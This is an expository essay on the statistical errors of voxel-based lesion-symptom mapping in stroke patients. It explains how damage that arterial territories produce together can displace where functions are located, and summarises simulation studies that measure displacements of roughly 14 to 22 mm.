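# Lesion-symptom mapping from non-random brain damage: its statistical errors and their lessons for ablation studies

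## What is lesion-symptom mapping and how is a map made?

Lesion-symptom mapping is a method for inferring what parts of the human brain do from the abilities people lose when those parts are damaged. A lesion is an area of damaged brain tissue. A deficit is a loss of function, which an examiner scores either as present or absent or on a scale. Researchers collect brain scans and test scores from a group of patients and look for places where damage is associated with a deficit. Much of the textbook account of where the brain handles language, memory and attention began with such patients. People who study artificial neural networks use similar reasoning in ablation, where they disable a component and record what the network can no longer do. Unlike them, researchers who study patients can't choose which part is damaged.

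Lesion-symptom mapping infers that a function needs a brain region if the function is lost after damage to that region. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, then damage to X is sufficient to impair Y, meaning that Y normally depends on X. It does not follow that only damage to X impairs Y. Amnesia, for instance, can follow lesions outside the hippocampus, the structure neurologists most closely associate with memory.

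Imaging healthy people cannot show whether a function needs a particular brain region. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen while a volunteer performs a task. It identifies regions that are active during the task, but the task may not need them. Joutsa and colleagues call this weakness the "causality gap". Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, argue that to show a function needs a region, someone has to disrupt the region and observe a deficit. There are few ways to do that in a living person. Magnetic pulses and weak currents applied through the skull reach only some of the cortex, and their use is limited to days. That leaves natural injury, which is why Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, call lesion-symptom mapping "the highest court of appeal" between rival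 theories of brain function.

Even a perfect lesion study shows only that a function needed the damaged tissue, perhaps just as a relay. Damage in one place also disrupts blood flow and signalling in distant, intact regions connected to it, an effect known as diaschisis. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* therefore concludes that locating the lesion is not the same as locating the lost function.

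### From one patient to a statistical map

In the classic case, from 1861, the French physician Paul Broca linked the loss of speech in his patient Louis Victor Leborgne, known as "Tan", to damage in the left frontal lobe. Part of that lobe, in the inferior frontal gyrus, is still called Broca's area. A single patient is weak evidence, and Broca also located the damage imprecisely. Later high-resolution scans of the lesions he described showed that they were larger and nearer the midline than he had reported, according to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*.

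Once X-ray computed tomography (CT) and then magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) made lesions visible in living patients, researchers began to pool cases by drawing the lesions of everyone with a given deficit on one standard brain and finding where the most lesions overlapped. But some parts of the brain are damaged more often than others whatever the symptom, so the overlap may only reflect their vulnerability. Subtraction addresses this by comparing these patients with others who have lesions but not the deficit. De Haan and Karnath give an example in *A hitchhiker’s guide to lesion-behaviour mapping*. Suppose 9 of 10 patients with the deficit have damage at some point in the brain, and so do 10 of 20 patients without it. The difference is 90% minus 50%, or 40 percentage points. This describes the sample, but subtraction doesn't estimate how likely such a difference would be by chance.

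*Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping* (Bates, Wilson and colleagues, 2003) supplied the missing test with a method, usually shortened to VLSM, that borrows its procedure from functional imaging. A scan consists of small cubes called voxels, often one or two millimetres on a side. At every voxel, VLSM compares the scores of patients who have damage there with those of patients who do not. The study applied it to 101 people with language impairments after a left-hemisphere stroke, using the speech fluency and spoken-language comprehension parts of a standard aphasia battery. Poor fluency was most strongly associated with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, and to a bundle of white matter in the parietal lobe. Poor comprehension was most strongly associated with damage to the middle temporal gyrus. Neither of the two famous language regions, Broca's area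 for speech and Wernicke's area for comprehension, showed the strongest association.

### The steps of a VLSM study

When recruiting for a study, de Haan and Karnath advise including every suitable patient who arrives within a set period, even those without the deficit. Excluding those patients brings back the overlap problem. The timing of the tests also matters because patients recover. Suppose two patients have equal damage to the critical area, but one is tested at once and has a deficit score of 54, while the other is tested after recovering by half and scores 27. An analysis that pools them treats the second lesion as less important, although both did the same harm. De Haan and Karnath therefore prefer scans and scores from the acute phase, the first days after the stroke, for studying how the healthy brain works. The founding study is open to criticism by that standard because its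 patients were tested at least a year after their strokes.

An expert, or a program supervised by an expert, then outlines the lesion on each slice of the scan. The result is a mask, a three-dimensional image in which each voxel is 1 if the tissue is damaged and 0 if it is intact, so the mask can't show partial damage. Outlining takes time and judgement. For the simulations in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, which Moore, Rorden and colleagues published in July 2026, a trained expert outlined the lesions of 959 stroke survivors by hand.

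Brains differ in size and shape, so they must be aligned for a given voxel to mark roughly the same anatomical place in everyone. Software first shifts, rotates and scales each brain to match a template, then bends it locally to improve the fit, and applies the same changes to the lesion mask. The lesion interferes with this alignment because the template has no matching dark or bright patch, so the software warps the image to reduce the mismatch. Analysts either set the software to ignore the damaged area or temporarily fill it with a mirror image of the healthy tissue on the other side. Even a good alignment matches the brain's overall shape but not its individual folds, so a VLSM map is blurred before any statistical analysis.

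Then the test. At each voxel the patients fall into two groups, damaged and intact, and for a score on a scale the traditional comparison is the two-sample t-test:

$$t_v = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{intact}} - \bar{y}_{\text{damaged}}}{s\,\sqrt{1/n_{\text{intact}} + 1/n_{\text{damaged}}}}$$

Here the two ȳ terms are the groups' mean scores at voxel *v*, the *n* terms are the numbers of patients in each group, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. A large positive value means that patients with damage at *v* do worse than the others by more than we would expect from the scatter of scores. Researchers leave out voxels that are damaged in few patients, often those damaged in fewer than 10% of the sample, because a very small group makes the denominator large and an empty group has no mean to compare.

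The t-test assumes normally distributed scores on a scale with even steps, and clinical scores often break both assumptions. Patients without the deficit cluster near the maximum while the rest spread out below it, and a step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not equal a step from 2 to 3. Many studies instead use the Brunner-Munzel test, which uses the rank order of the scores. In simulations that de Haan and Karnath cite, it detected more true effects than the t-test when scores were skewed and produced about as few false positives.

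Fisher's exact test is the common choice for a yes-or-no deficit, and the subtraction example shows how it works. Of the 30 patients, 19 have damage at the voxel and 10 have the deficit. If damage and deficit were unrelated, the probability that 9 or more of the 10 impaired patients would be among the 19 by chance is about 3.7%, found by counting the possible arrangements. The calculation assumes that both totals were fixed in advance, which a clinic cannot arrange, and this makes the test somewhat too strict. De Haan and Karnath recommend a variant devised by Liebermeister in 1877, whose false positive rate stays closer to the nominal rate.

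A probability of 3.7% would pass the usual 5% threshold if there were one voxel. There are tens of thousands. At a 5% threshold, 100 tests on pure noise yield five false positives on average, and if the tests are independent the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Three remedies are in use:

- Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Mah and colleagues worked with 90,469 voxel locations, and over that many tests a 1% threshold shrinks to about one in nine million at each voxel. This keeps false alarms out, but it overcorrects, because neighbouring voxels tend to share their damage and so do not amount to separate tests.
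- Permutation shuffles the scores among the patients, thousands of times, and recomputes the whole map after each shuffle. The analyst notes the most extreme value anywhere in each shuffled map and keeps only those real voxels that beat 95% of these extremes. Since the masks stay as they are, the threshold takes account of the way damage clusters.
- False discovery rate correction tolerates some errors and limits their expected share among the voxels declared significant, usually to 5%. More voxels survive, and de Haan and Karnath warn that in samples of 30 to 60 patients the true share of false ones can be considerably higher.

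The voxels that pass the threshold typically form one or more clusters, which researchers compare with a brain atlas to name the region. They often summarise a cluster by its centre of mass. Mah and colleagues point out that, under the ordinary logic of significance testing, every voxel over the threshold has the same status, so having the highest statistic does not make a voxel the location of the function.

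VLSM is a mass-univariate analysis, meaning that it tests each location separately and ignores damage elsewhere. A multivariate analysis uses a single model to predict the deficit from damage at all locations together. Mass-univariate analysis still dominates. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "currently the most popular lesion mapping technique", and the 2026 simulation study still treats it as the traditional choice, while noting that multivariate methods are becoming more common. New clinical studies still use VLSM. *Modality-specific sustained attention deficits in aphasia* (December 2025) used it with a 10% minimum overlap and 1,000 permutations, and *Network‐level disconnectivity tracks poststroke depressive symptom improvement* (May 2026) used it with the same minimum and a false discovery rate correction.

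### Why the data come from strokes, and what the arteries do to them

De Haan and Karnath counted 181 lesion studies published between 1995 and 2015, of which 66.3% used stroke patients only. Head injury accounted for 10.5%, brain tumours for 5.5%, and mixed causes for 9.9%. Stroke is well suited to these studies because it is sudden, so patients can be tested before the brain has reorganised. Modern scans also show the dead tissue with a fairly clear edge. Head injuries also tear nerve fibres across wide areas, and the full extent of the tearing is visible only under a microscope. Gliomas, the most common malignant tumours that arise in the brain itself, spread into tissue that looks normal on a scan. They also grow slowly enough for other regions to take over some of the damaged tissue's functions before the tumour is diagnosed.

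A drawback of using strokes is that the layout of the blood vessels determines where the damage occurs. In an ischaemic stroke, the more common kind, a blocked artery deprives the tissue it supplies of blood. Three main arteries supply each cerebral hemisphere. The anterior cerebral artery mainly supplies the inner surface next to the midline, and the posterior cerebral artery supplies the back and much of the underside. The middle cerebral artery, which strokes affect most often, supplies the insula, some deep structures and most of the outer surface, including the classical language regions of the left hemisphere.

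The damage from a stroke depends on where the artery is blocked. A clot in the trunk of the middle cerebral artery can destroy frontal, temporal and parietal tissue together, while a clot in one of its branches destroys only the tissue that branch supplies. Tissue near the trunk is therefore damaged in many different lesions, and outlying tissue in fewer. In their 2023 review, Moore and colleagues overlaid the lesions of 100 patients with strokes of the right middle cerebral artery and found that damage was uneven even within that territory. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) found that lesions overlapped most, and were most strongly correlated, in the temporal and lower parietal lobes. Arterial boundaries need not match the boundaries between functions, so regions with unrelated functions may share an artery, and regions that work together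 may be supplied by different ones.

This threatens an assumption behind every VLSM map. The test at each voxel uses only the damage at that voxel, so its result is informative about that voxel only if damage elsewhere does not distort the comparison. According to Mah and colleagues, damage to each voxel must be independent of damage to any other. When voxels are supplied by the same arterial branch, one that has nothing to do with the function can pass the test because it tends to be damaged along with a neighbour that the function depends on. Correction for multiple tests does not prevent this error, because it screens out associations that arise by chance, and this association is real.

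In their first paper, Bates and colleagues noted that the insula might appear to matter for fluency because lesions there also damaged Broca's area. They checked by repeating the analysis with the state of one voxel at the centre of Broca's area as a covariate, which removes the part of the scores that voxel alone can predict. The insula still predicted fluency. When they instead held the insula constant, Broca's area contributed little. In the same kind of test, the middle temporal gyrus held up better than Wernicke's area as a predictor of comprehension. The check was sensible, but each analysis held constant only one voxel, in a region the researchers already suspected, so damage elsewhere on the arterial tree could still distort the result.

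## Why does correlated damage put a function in the wrong place?

When strokes damage two areas together, an irrelevant area can show a stronger statistical link to the deficit than the area whose damage causes it. Mah and colleagues explain this with a drawing of two areas, A and B. The function depends only on A, and damage to any part of A disrupts it. Each lesion covers a different part of A, but all of them cover the same part of B. Any one voxel in A is therefore damaged in only some of the patients with the deficit, while the shared voxels in B are damaged in all of them. VLSM tests one voxel at a time, so its map peaks in B.

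In stroke patients, B could be the tissue near the trunk of the middle cerebral artery, which many different lesions share. Moore and colleagues place it there in a diagram of the same error, with the critical area further out. Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, used principal component analysis to group voxels that tended to be damaged together in 70 people with long-standing aphasia after a stroke. Most of the 17 resulting clusters matched the territories of branches of the middle cerebral artery. The voxel damaged most often, in 56 of the 70 patients, was in a bundle of white matter called the arcuate fasciculus.

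Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, distinguish the critical part of a lesion, which causes the symptom, from the incidental part, which only accompanies it. Researchers can't separate the two from a single patient, because they observe only that the whole lesion occurs with the symptom. Across many patients, Seghier and Price expect the critical part to be much the same and the incidental part to vary. In the drawing by Mah and colleagues, the incidental part is instead more consistent than the critical part, and this moves the peak.

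### An example with 100 patients

Suppose the critical area has three parts, a1, a2 and a3, and b is a location in the irrelevant area. A hundred patients have the following damage:

| Patients | Damaged locations | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a1 and b | yes |
| 20 | a2 and b | yes |
| 20 | a3 and b | yes |
| 10 | b only | no |
| 30 | none of the four | no |

Of the 70 patients with damage at b, 60 have the deficit, and none of the other 30 does. All 20 patients with damage at a1 have it, but so do 40 of the other 80, because they lost a2 or a3 instead. The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

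$$\varphi = \frac{ps - qr}{\sqrt{(p+q)(r+s)(p+r)(q+s)}}$$

Among patients with damage at the location, *p* have the deficit and *q* do not. Among patients without damage there, *r* have the deficit and *s* do not. A value of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match. For the two locations,

$$\varphi_b = \frac{60 \times 30 - 10 \times 0}{\sqrt{70 \times 30 \times 60 \times 40}} = 0.80, \qquad \varphi_{a1} = \frac{20 \times 40 - 0 \times 40}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 60 \times 40}} = 0.41$$

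The values for a2 and a3 are the same as for a1, so the map peaks at b. Correcting for multiple tests makes the error worse. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for b and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a1. At the threshold of one in nine million that Mah and colleagues used, only b is significant, so the map would show the irrelevant area and no part of the critical one.

This happens because a1 has more exceptions than b. Forty patients have the deficit although a1 is intact, while only 10 have lost b without having the deficit. All 40 have damage to another part of the same area as a1. An analysis of all four locations together could use that information, but a test of a1 alone cannot.

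Seghier and Price set out two logical criteria. Damage at a location is sufficient for a symptom if everyone with that damage has the symptom, and necessary if everyone with the symptom has that damage. In the example, damage at a1 is sufficient but not necessary, while damage at b looks necessary but is not sufficient. Phi combines both kinds of exception in one number, and b has fewer exceptions in total. A researcher could see from the table that damage at a1 never occurs without the deficit, while damage at b sometimes does. This rarely works with real data, because deficits have other causes and tests are noisy, so every location has exceptions of both kinds.

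The 10 patients who lost only b are the direct evidence that b is irrelevant. Without them, damage at b would match the deficit perfectly. With the other groups unchanged, it would take 47 such patients for damage at a1 to match the deficit better than damage at b. A researcher can't arrange for more of them, since their number depends on how often a stroke damages b and spares the critical area.

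Testing whole regions would avoid the problem if the outline of A were already known. Scoring each patient for damage anywhere in A would then give a correlation of 1.00 with the deficit. But Nachev (2014), replying in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* to critics who had proposed analysing large predefined regions, objects that finding such outlines is the purpose of lesion mapping. Suppose an atlas instead puts a1 and a2 in one region and a3 and b in another. Phi is then 0.67 for the first region and 0.80 for the second. The peak is now in a region that contains some critical tissue, but its value comes entirely from b. Once the analysis has merged a3 with b, no later step can separate them.

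### A formula for the error

The same reasoning works for any number of locations if their effects add up. Let β*ₖ* be the amount that damage at location *k* adds to the deficit, and suppose that any other causes of the deficit are unrelated to where the damage is. The average deficit among patients with damage at some location *j* is then a baseline plus, for each *k*, β*ₖ* times the share of those patients who also have damage at *k*. The average for patients in whom *j* is intact has the same form. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline and leaves the difference that VLSM estimates at *j*:

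$$\Delta_j = \sum_k \beta_k \left[ P(k \text{ damaged} \mid j \text{ damaged}) - P(k \text{ damaged} \mid j \text{ intact}) \right]$$

When *k* is *j* itself, the bracket is 1 − 0, so that term is the true effect of *j*. The other terms are error. Another location *k* contributes to the error only if damage there affects the deficit and is either more common or less common in patients with damage at *j* than in patients without it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the comparison at *j* leaves out the damage at *k*.

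In the example, β is 1 for each part of A and 0 for b. No patient lost two parts of A, so the effects add up exactly. Each part of A is damaged in 20 of the 70 patients with damage at b and in none of the others, so each contributes 20/70. The total for b is 60/70, or 0.86, even though damage at b has no effect.

The error at a1 goes in the other direction. The term for a1 itself is 1, but a2 and a3 are never damaged together with a1, and each is damaged in 20 of the 80 patients whose a1 is intact. They each contribute −0.25, which leaves a difference of 0.50. These 80 patients are a poor comparison group because half of them have the deficit from damage to a2 or a3. So correlated damage makes b appear to have a large effect that it doesn't have, and it halves the apparent effect of a1.

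If damage at each location were independent of damage at the others, every bracket except the one for *j* would be zero, and VLSM would estimate the true effect. Xu and colleagues imagine a disease that would nearly meet this condition by destroying single voxels at random. For a function that depends on one area, the map would become more precise with each additional patient.

Their comparison with functional imaging also explains why the statistical method that VLSM borrowed from it works better there. The small vessels behind the fMRI signal operate on a scale finer than a voxel, so two voxels that are active together are probably functionally related, whereas two that a stroke destroys together may share only an artery.

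### Why more patients and repeated studies do not help

The formula does not include sample size. If a study recruits 1,000 patients in the same proportions as before, 700 have damage at b and 600 of those have the deficit. Phi is still 0.80 for b and 0.41 for a1, but the p-values fall to roughly 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for b and 10⁻⁵¹ for a1. The standard error of the difference at b shrinks from about 0.04 to 0.01, so the estimate is more precise, but it is still 0.86 when the effect of b is zero.

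One advantage of the larger study is that all three parts of A now pass the strict threshold, so the critical area appears on the map. But b is still the peak, and the separate tests give no reason to discard it. Other irrelevant locations with weaker links to A may also pass the threshold, since a large enough sample makes any association significant, including one due to shared blood supply. Xu and colleagues call this kind of failure silent because impressive significance values hide it.

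A second team faces the same difficulty because its patients' arteries are much the same. In samples of 100 patients each, one hospital might have 7 who lost only b and another might have 13, but if the patients were otherwise similar, b would rank first in both samples. Mah and colleagues conclude that agreement between research groups offers no reassurance.

Moore and colleagues advise researchers to judge a result by whether it recurs in different patient groups and under different types of analysis, reasoning that true findings should be consistent and unreliable ones should fluctuate. This works for chance errors but not for b, which would recur as reliably as any true finding.

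Agreement between studies should count for more when their patients' brain damage has different causes. Two stroke studies could agree because they share an error that comes from the layout of the arteries. Moore and colleagues note that tumours and head injuries are also unevenly distributed in the brain, but in their own ways. An error that comes from the arteries is therefore less likely to appear in the same place among patients with tumours.

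### Deficits that depend on several regions

The three parts of A need not be neighbours. They could be separate regions in different lobes, any one of which causes the deficit when damaged, and the calculation would be the same. To see what happens as the number of critical regions grows, keep the 60 patients with the deficit and divide them equally among the regions, with b damaged in all of them as before:

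| Critical regions | Patients with damage to each | Phi for each critical region | Phi for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the mild form of the error, in which VLSM finds the right area but is likely to report an irrelevant neighbour as well. Sperber describes this form in a doctoral thesis on lesion mapping. With two critical regions, b already has the higher correlation. With six, each critical region has a correlation of only 0.27, so a small study could easily miss it.

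Lesion mapping also misses regions in practice. *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* examined cases where lesions at different sites can cause the same deficit, and found that voxel-based tests missed sites that repeated rounds of analysis could recover. The areas that reached significance were also much smaller than the lesions that caused the deficit, and sometimes a subset of the patients accounted for the result.

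Xu and colleagues argue that researchers confuse missing a region with putting it in the wrong place. Suppose a function depends on two regions, X and Y, and each is damaged in 20% of patients, independently of the other and of damage elsewhere. If damage to either region causes the deficit, everyone with damage at X has it, and so do 20% of the rest, so the difference at X is 0.8. If the deficit requires damage to both, only 20% of the patients with damage at X have it and none of the others do, so the difference is 0.2. The smaller difference takes more patients to detect, but in both cases the expected difference at an irrelevant location is zero, so the function isn't mapped to the wrong place.

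Nachev makes the same distinction in his letter. He notes that voxel-by-voxel statistics did not stop fMRI researchers from discovering networks of regions. He thinks researchers should abandon such statistics for stroke data mainly because of the structure of the lesions, and only secondarily because of the complexity of the brain.

In *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) show how the two complications combine, using an artificial brain of 42 × 42 pixels with three critical areas. For each version of the experiment, they scattered 400 narrow, elliptical lesions over the grid. The lesions were either simple, pointing in random directions, or structured, with a direction that depended on their location. Under the simple deficit rule, damage to any one of the three areas was enough to cause a deficit. Under the complex rule, a deficit required damage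 to the first area and to either the second or the third. A lesion had to overlap the critical tissue by 10% to count. They then applied Fisher's exact test at every pixel, with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

This procedure can broadly be relied on to recover the three areas only when both the lesions and the rule are simple. When structured lesions were combined with the complex rule, the map showed a highly significant region that looked very different from the true one.

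The two sets of lesions differed in which pixels were damaged together. They covered the grid with comparable density, so the failure did not arise because some pixels were damaged much more often than others. Real studies usually publish an overlay map of how many patients have damage at each voxel. This map does not show which voxels tend to be damaged together, so it can look even when the problem is present.

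The result for simple lesions under the complex rule seems to conflict with the claim that a complicated function only makes the map fainter. The size of the lesions probably explains this. Xu and colleagues imagine a disease that destroys one voxel at a time, but an ellipse that reaches two separate areas must also damage tissue between them, so damage at neighbouring locations is correlated even when the ellipses are placed at random. Under the complex rule, every patient with the deficit has such a lesion, so the tissue in between also becomes associated with the deficit.

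Researchers accept this mechanism but disagree about how much it matters. Xu and colleagues maintain that ignoring the structure of lesions completely invalidates lesion mapping. Sperber calls the error a clear limitation but does not think it justifies abandoning the method or its past findings, and argues that theory alone cannot settle the question. The 100-patient example supports that last point, because the mechanism can put the peak in the right or wrong area depending on how many critical regions there are and how many patients lose b alone. I could have chosen those numbers to favour either side.

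## How large is the error in maps made from real strokes?

The size of the error depends on which parts of the brain strokes damage together, which an invented table of patients can't show. Researchers also can't check a real map against the truth. To measure the error in a map of speech fluency, they would already need to know which tissue fluency depends on, and they use lesion mapping to find that out. Mah and colleagues call such a check "viciously circular". Functional imaging can't provide the answer either, because a region can be active during a task that doesn't need it.

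A ground-truth simulation gets around this by combining real lesions with invented deficits. The researcher takes the lesion masks of actual patients, which contain whatever correlations the arteries produce, and sets aside the patients' test scores. The researcher then picks a location in the brain, stipulates that an imaginary function depends on it, and assigns the deficit to every patient whose lesion includes that location and to nobody else. An ordinary VLSM analysis of these invented scores produces a map. Because the researcher knows the true location, they can measure the error as the distance between it and the location on the map.

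The error may differ from place to place, so the researcher repeats the procedure across the brain. If the other damage around each location were random, the errors would point in all directions and average out to zero. Errors that consistently point the same way are evidence of a bias in the lesions. Researchers now routinely use this approach to test new methods. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (September 2026) uses it this way and cites eleven earlier studies that did the same, the first from 2014.

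### The displacement in 581 strokes

Mah and colleagues used the scans of 581 patients whom University College London Hospitals had assessed for a possible acute stroke. They included every patient with radiological signs of an ischaemic stroke and a lesion of at least 216 mm³, the volume of a cube 6 mm on a side. A program outlined the lesions, and the team flipped images so that all the lesions lay in the same hemisphere.

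They then ran 90,469 simulations, one for each voxel damaged in at least four patients. In each simulation, the function depended on that voxel alone. They applied Fisher's exact test at every voxel, with a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level, and took the centre of mass of the significant cluster as the location VLSM inferred.

On average this centre was 15.7 mm from the true voxel (standard deviation 9.15 mm), far enough to move a function into a different lobe, or from the cortex into the white matter beneath it. The errors also followed the layout of the arteries. Locations in the cortex shifted towards deep white matter, and those in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. Nachev thinks errors of this size explain why so many lesion studies have placed functions in white matter.

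These simulations were the easiest possible case for VLSM. Everyone with damage at the true voxel had the deficit and nobody else did, so the correlation there was perfect. The true voxel was therefore always in the significant cluster and always at its peak, though voxels with exactly the same pattern of damage could tie with it. The error was in the cluster's centre, which shifted away from the true voxel.

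A small calculation shows why. Suppose 20 of the 581 patients have damage at the critical voxel and therefore have the deficit. An irrelevant voxel nearer the trunk of the artery is damaged in 60 patients, including all 20 with the deficit. Another irrelevant voxel, further out, is damaged in only 4 patients, all of them among the 20. Forty patients have damage at the nearer voxel but no deficit, which seems to be strong evidence that this voxel is not critical. There are no such patients for the further voxel. Yet Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²² for the nearer voxel and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the further one, so only the nearer voxel passes the corrected threshold of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. It would still be significant if 250 patients had damage there and 230 of them had no deficit.

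So the cluster spreads far towards the trunk, where many patients have damage, and stops early on the outer side, where few do, which pulls its centre of mass towards the trunk. In these simulations, reporting the peak would have given the right answer every time, but naming the region at the centre of the cluster, or the region containing most of it, would often have given the wrong one. Mah and colleagues describe the latter two methods as established ways of reporting a result.

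A function that depends on a single voxel is unrealistic, so the team also simulated functions that depend on Brodmann areas (BAs), the numbered regions of the cortex that Korbinian Brodmann defined in 1909 by the arrangement of their cells. A patient whose lesion covered at least 20% of the chosen area and the white matter just below it had a 90% chance of the deficit. Different patients could now lose different parts of the critical area, so the peak could also move.

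The centre of the cluster was on average 15.9 mm (SD 17.6 mm) from the centre of the true area, and the peak voxel was on average 15.2 mm (SD 18.2 mm) from that centre. The 20% rule did not cause this error, since the displacement still averaged 13.6 mm when the team varied the required damage from 5% to 60% in steps of 5 points.

The standard deviations matter as much as the means. Because a distance can't be negative, a mean of 15.9 mm with a standard deviation of 17.6 mm implies that some areas moved by more than 33 mm. So 16 mm is not a reliable margin of error around any published location, because some functions will be close to their locations on a VLSM map and others will be several centimetres away.

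The simulations give a direction and distance of displacement for every voxel. Mah and colleagues considered using these to correct published maps by moving each result back, but rejected the idea. The displacements are valid only for functions that depend on a single voxel-sized location. A function that depends on a larger area, or on two areas, would need different displacements, and the researcher would have to know which case applied before making the correction.

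### The cases of spatial neglect and picture naming

People with visuospatial neglect fail to notice things on one side of space, usually the left, after damage to the right hemisphere. Researchers have long disagreed about which damage causes it. Some lesion studies, supported by functional imaging, linked it to two areas: BA 39, in the lower parietal lobe, and BA 44, in the inferior frontal gyrus. Another lesion study linked it instead to the superior temporal gyrus, the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe.

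Mah and colleagues tested whether the second answer could arise even if the first were true. They made up a deficit that occurred in 90% of patients with damage to at least a fifth of either BA 39 or BA 44, and in which the superior temporal gyrus had no role. When they ran VLSM on the 581 patients, the region it identified lay mostly outside both true areas and was centred in the superior temporal gyrus.

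The position of the centre is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect map of two separate areas would also have its centre somewhere between them. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not use centres of mass when they later simulated the same pair. The result is serious because most of the highlighted tissue was irrelevant to the deficit.

The real study could therefore have implicated the superior temporal gyrus even if that region had nothing to do with neglect. This does not show that the study was wrong. VLSM would probably also have implicated the region if neglect did depend on it, so we can't tell from the published map which explanation is right. Mah and colleagues do not claim that BA 39 and BA 44 are the true sites. Better evidence would come from patients who lost the superior temporal gyrus but kept both BA 39 and BA 44, and from patients with the opposite pattern.

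Their second case was picture naming, which lesion studies have placed at various points between the front tip of the temporal lobe and the back of its outer surface. The invented deficit followed damage to either BA 38, at the tip, or BA 37, at the back. The centre of the resulting map was again in neither area. The map was also strongly biased towards BA 38, even though it is the smaller area. Mah and colleagues think this is because damage varies less from patient to patient near the course of the middle cerebral artery. A researcher who obtained this map from real patients might conclude that naming depends mostly on the tip of the temporal lobe, even if it depended equally on both areas.

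A multivariate analysis of the same lesions was much more accurate than VLSM for both invented deficits, so the data contained information that VLSM had not used.

Mah and colleagues argue that failure on one plausible pair is enough to put every other pair in doubt. That is a fair warning to anyone relying on a particular map. But they chose these pairs because the literature on them was already in dispute, and two such cases aren't enough to estimate how often VLSM fails when a function depends on two areas. Zhao and colleagues retested both pairs in their 70 patients with aphasia, and in each case the significant region was large and extended beyond the true areas.

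### Measurements in other patients

Inoue, Madhyastha and colleagues reached a similar figure in the same year with their own simulator, in *What affects detectability of lesion–deficit relationships in lesion studies?* (2014). They used the lesions of 351 people from the Iowa Patient Registry and simulated deficits that each resulted from damage to one anatomical region. The inferred location was wrong by 2 cm on average, and in 87% of cases its centre of mass fell in the wrong anatomical region.

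The 87% figure is probably more useful to readers of lesion studies, since most studies report their results as the name of a region. It depends on the atlas, though, because a 2 cm error crosses more borders when the regions are small. Inoue and colleagues also tried another voxel-by-voxel statistic in place of VLSM, two corrections for multiple tests, and an adjustment for lesion size, but none of these removed the error.

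They describe the errors as pointing towards parts of the brain where more patients have damage, whereas Mah and colleagues describe them as following the arteries. In stroke patients these directions are largely the same, because lesions overlap most near the trunk of the middle cerebral artery. In the calculation with 20 patients, the cluster spreads towards the trunk both because damage there accompanies damage at the critical voxel and because enough patients have damage there for the test to reach significance.

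Zhao and colleagues repeated Mah and colleagues' procedure on their own 70 patients, with a less strict correction for multiple tests. They simulated functions that each depended on one of 57,632 voxels or one of 29 Brodmann areas. They also added a new simulation, in which a function depended on one of the clusters of voxels they had found in the lesions, which were mostly arterial territories.

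| Study | Patients | What the invented deficit depended on | Mean displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mah and colleagues | 581 | One voxel | 15.7 mm |
| Mah and colleagues | 581 | One Brodmann area | 15.9 mm |
| Inoue and colleagues | 351 | One anatomical region | about 20 mm |
| Zhao and colleagues | 70 | One voxel | 16.3 mm |
| Zhao and colleagues | 70 | One Brodmann area | 22.5 mm |
| Zhao and colleagues | 70 | One cluster of voxels damaged together | 13.9 mm |

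The error was smallest, at 13.9 mm, when the boundaries of the function matched those of the blood supply. The difference from single voxels was only just significant (p = 0.049), while the difference from Brodmann areas was clearer (p = 0.012). We would expect this if a stroke tends to destroy most of a territory at once, because the critical area and the typical lesion would then have similar outlines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that accounting for arterial territories might help researchers locate functions. But the simulation provides evidence about the shape of lesions, and there is no reason for a function to stop where an artery's territory does. I would read 13.9 mm as the error in an unusually favourable case, especially since the team tested the clusters on the same 70 patients used to derive them.

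The largest errors in these patients were at the edges of the middle cerebral artery's territory. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because few of their patients had damage there, which makes the estimates noisy, and because the exact border between neighbouring arteries' territories differs from person to person.

The newest and largest measurement of this error is the 2026 simulation by Moore and colleagues, with 959 stroke survivors. They covered the brain with spherical targets about 2 cm across, 671 of which had damage in enough patients to test. For each target, they gave each patient an invented score equal to the percentage of the target that the patient's lesion had destroyed. They ran 384,780 analyses, nearly all mass-univariate, varying the patients, statistical tests and corrections.

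They measured overlap with the target instead of distance from it, so their results can't go in the table. Of the univariate analyses, 72.0% produced a significant result, and only 66.7% of those included any part of the target. On average, 96.2% of the significant voxels were outside the target. The average Dice coefficient was 0.05. This coefficient is twice the volume that two regions share divided by the sum of their volumes, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

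Some of these numbers look worse than they are. A false voxel 1 mm outside the target counts the same as one in another lobe, so a small target inside a large lesion produces many false voxels even if the map is centred correctly. The averages also include designs that few researchers would choose.

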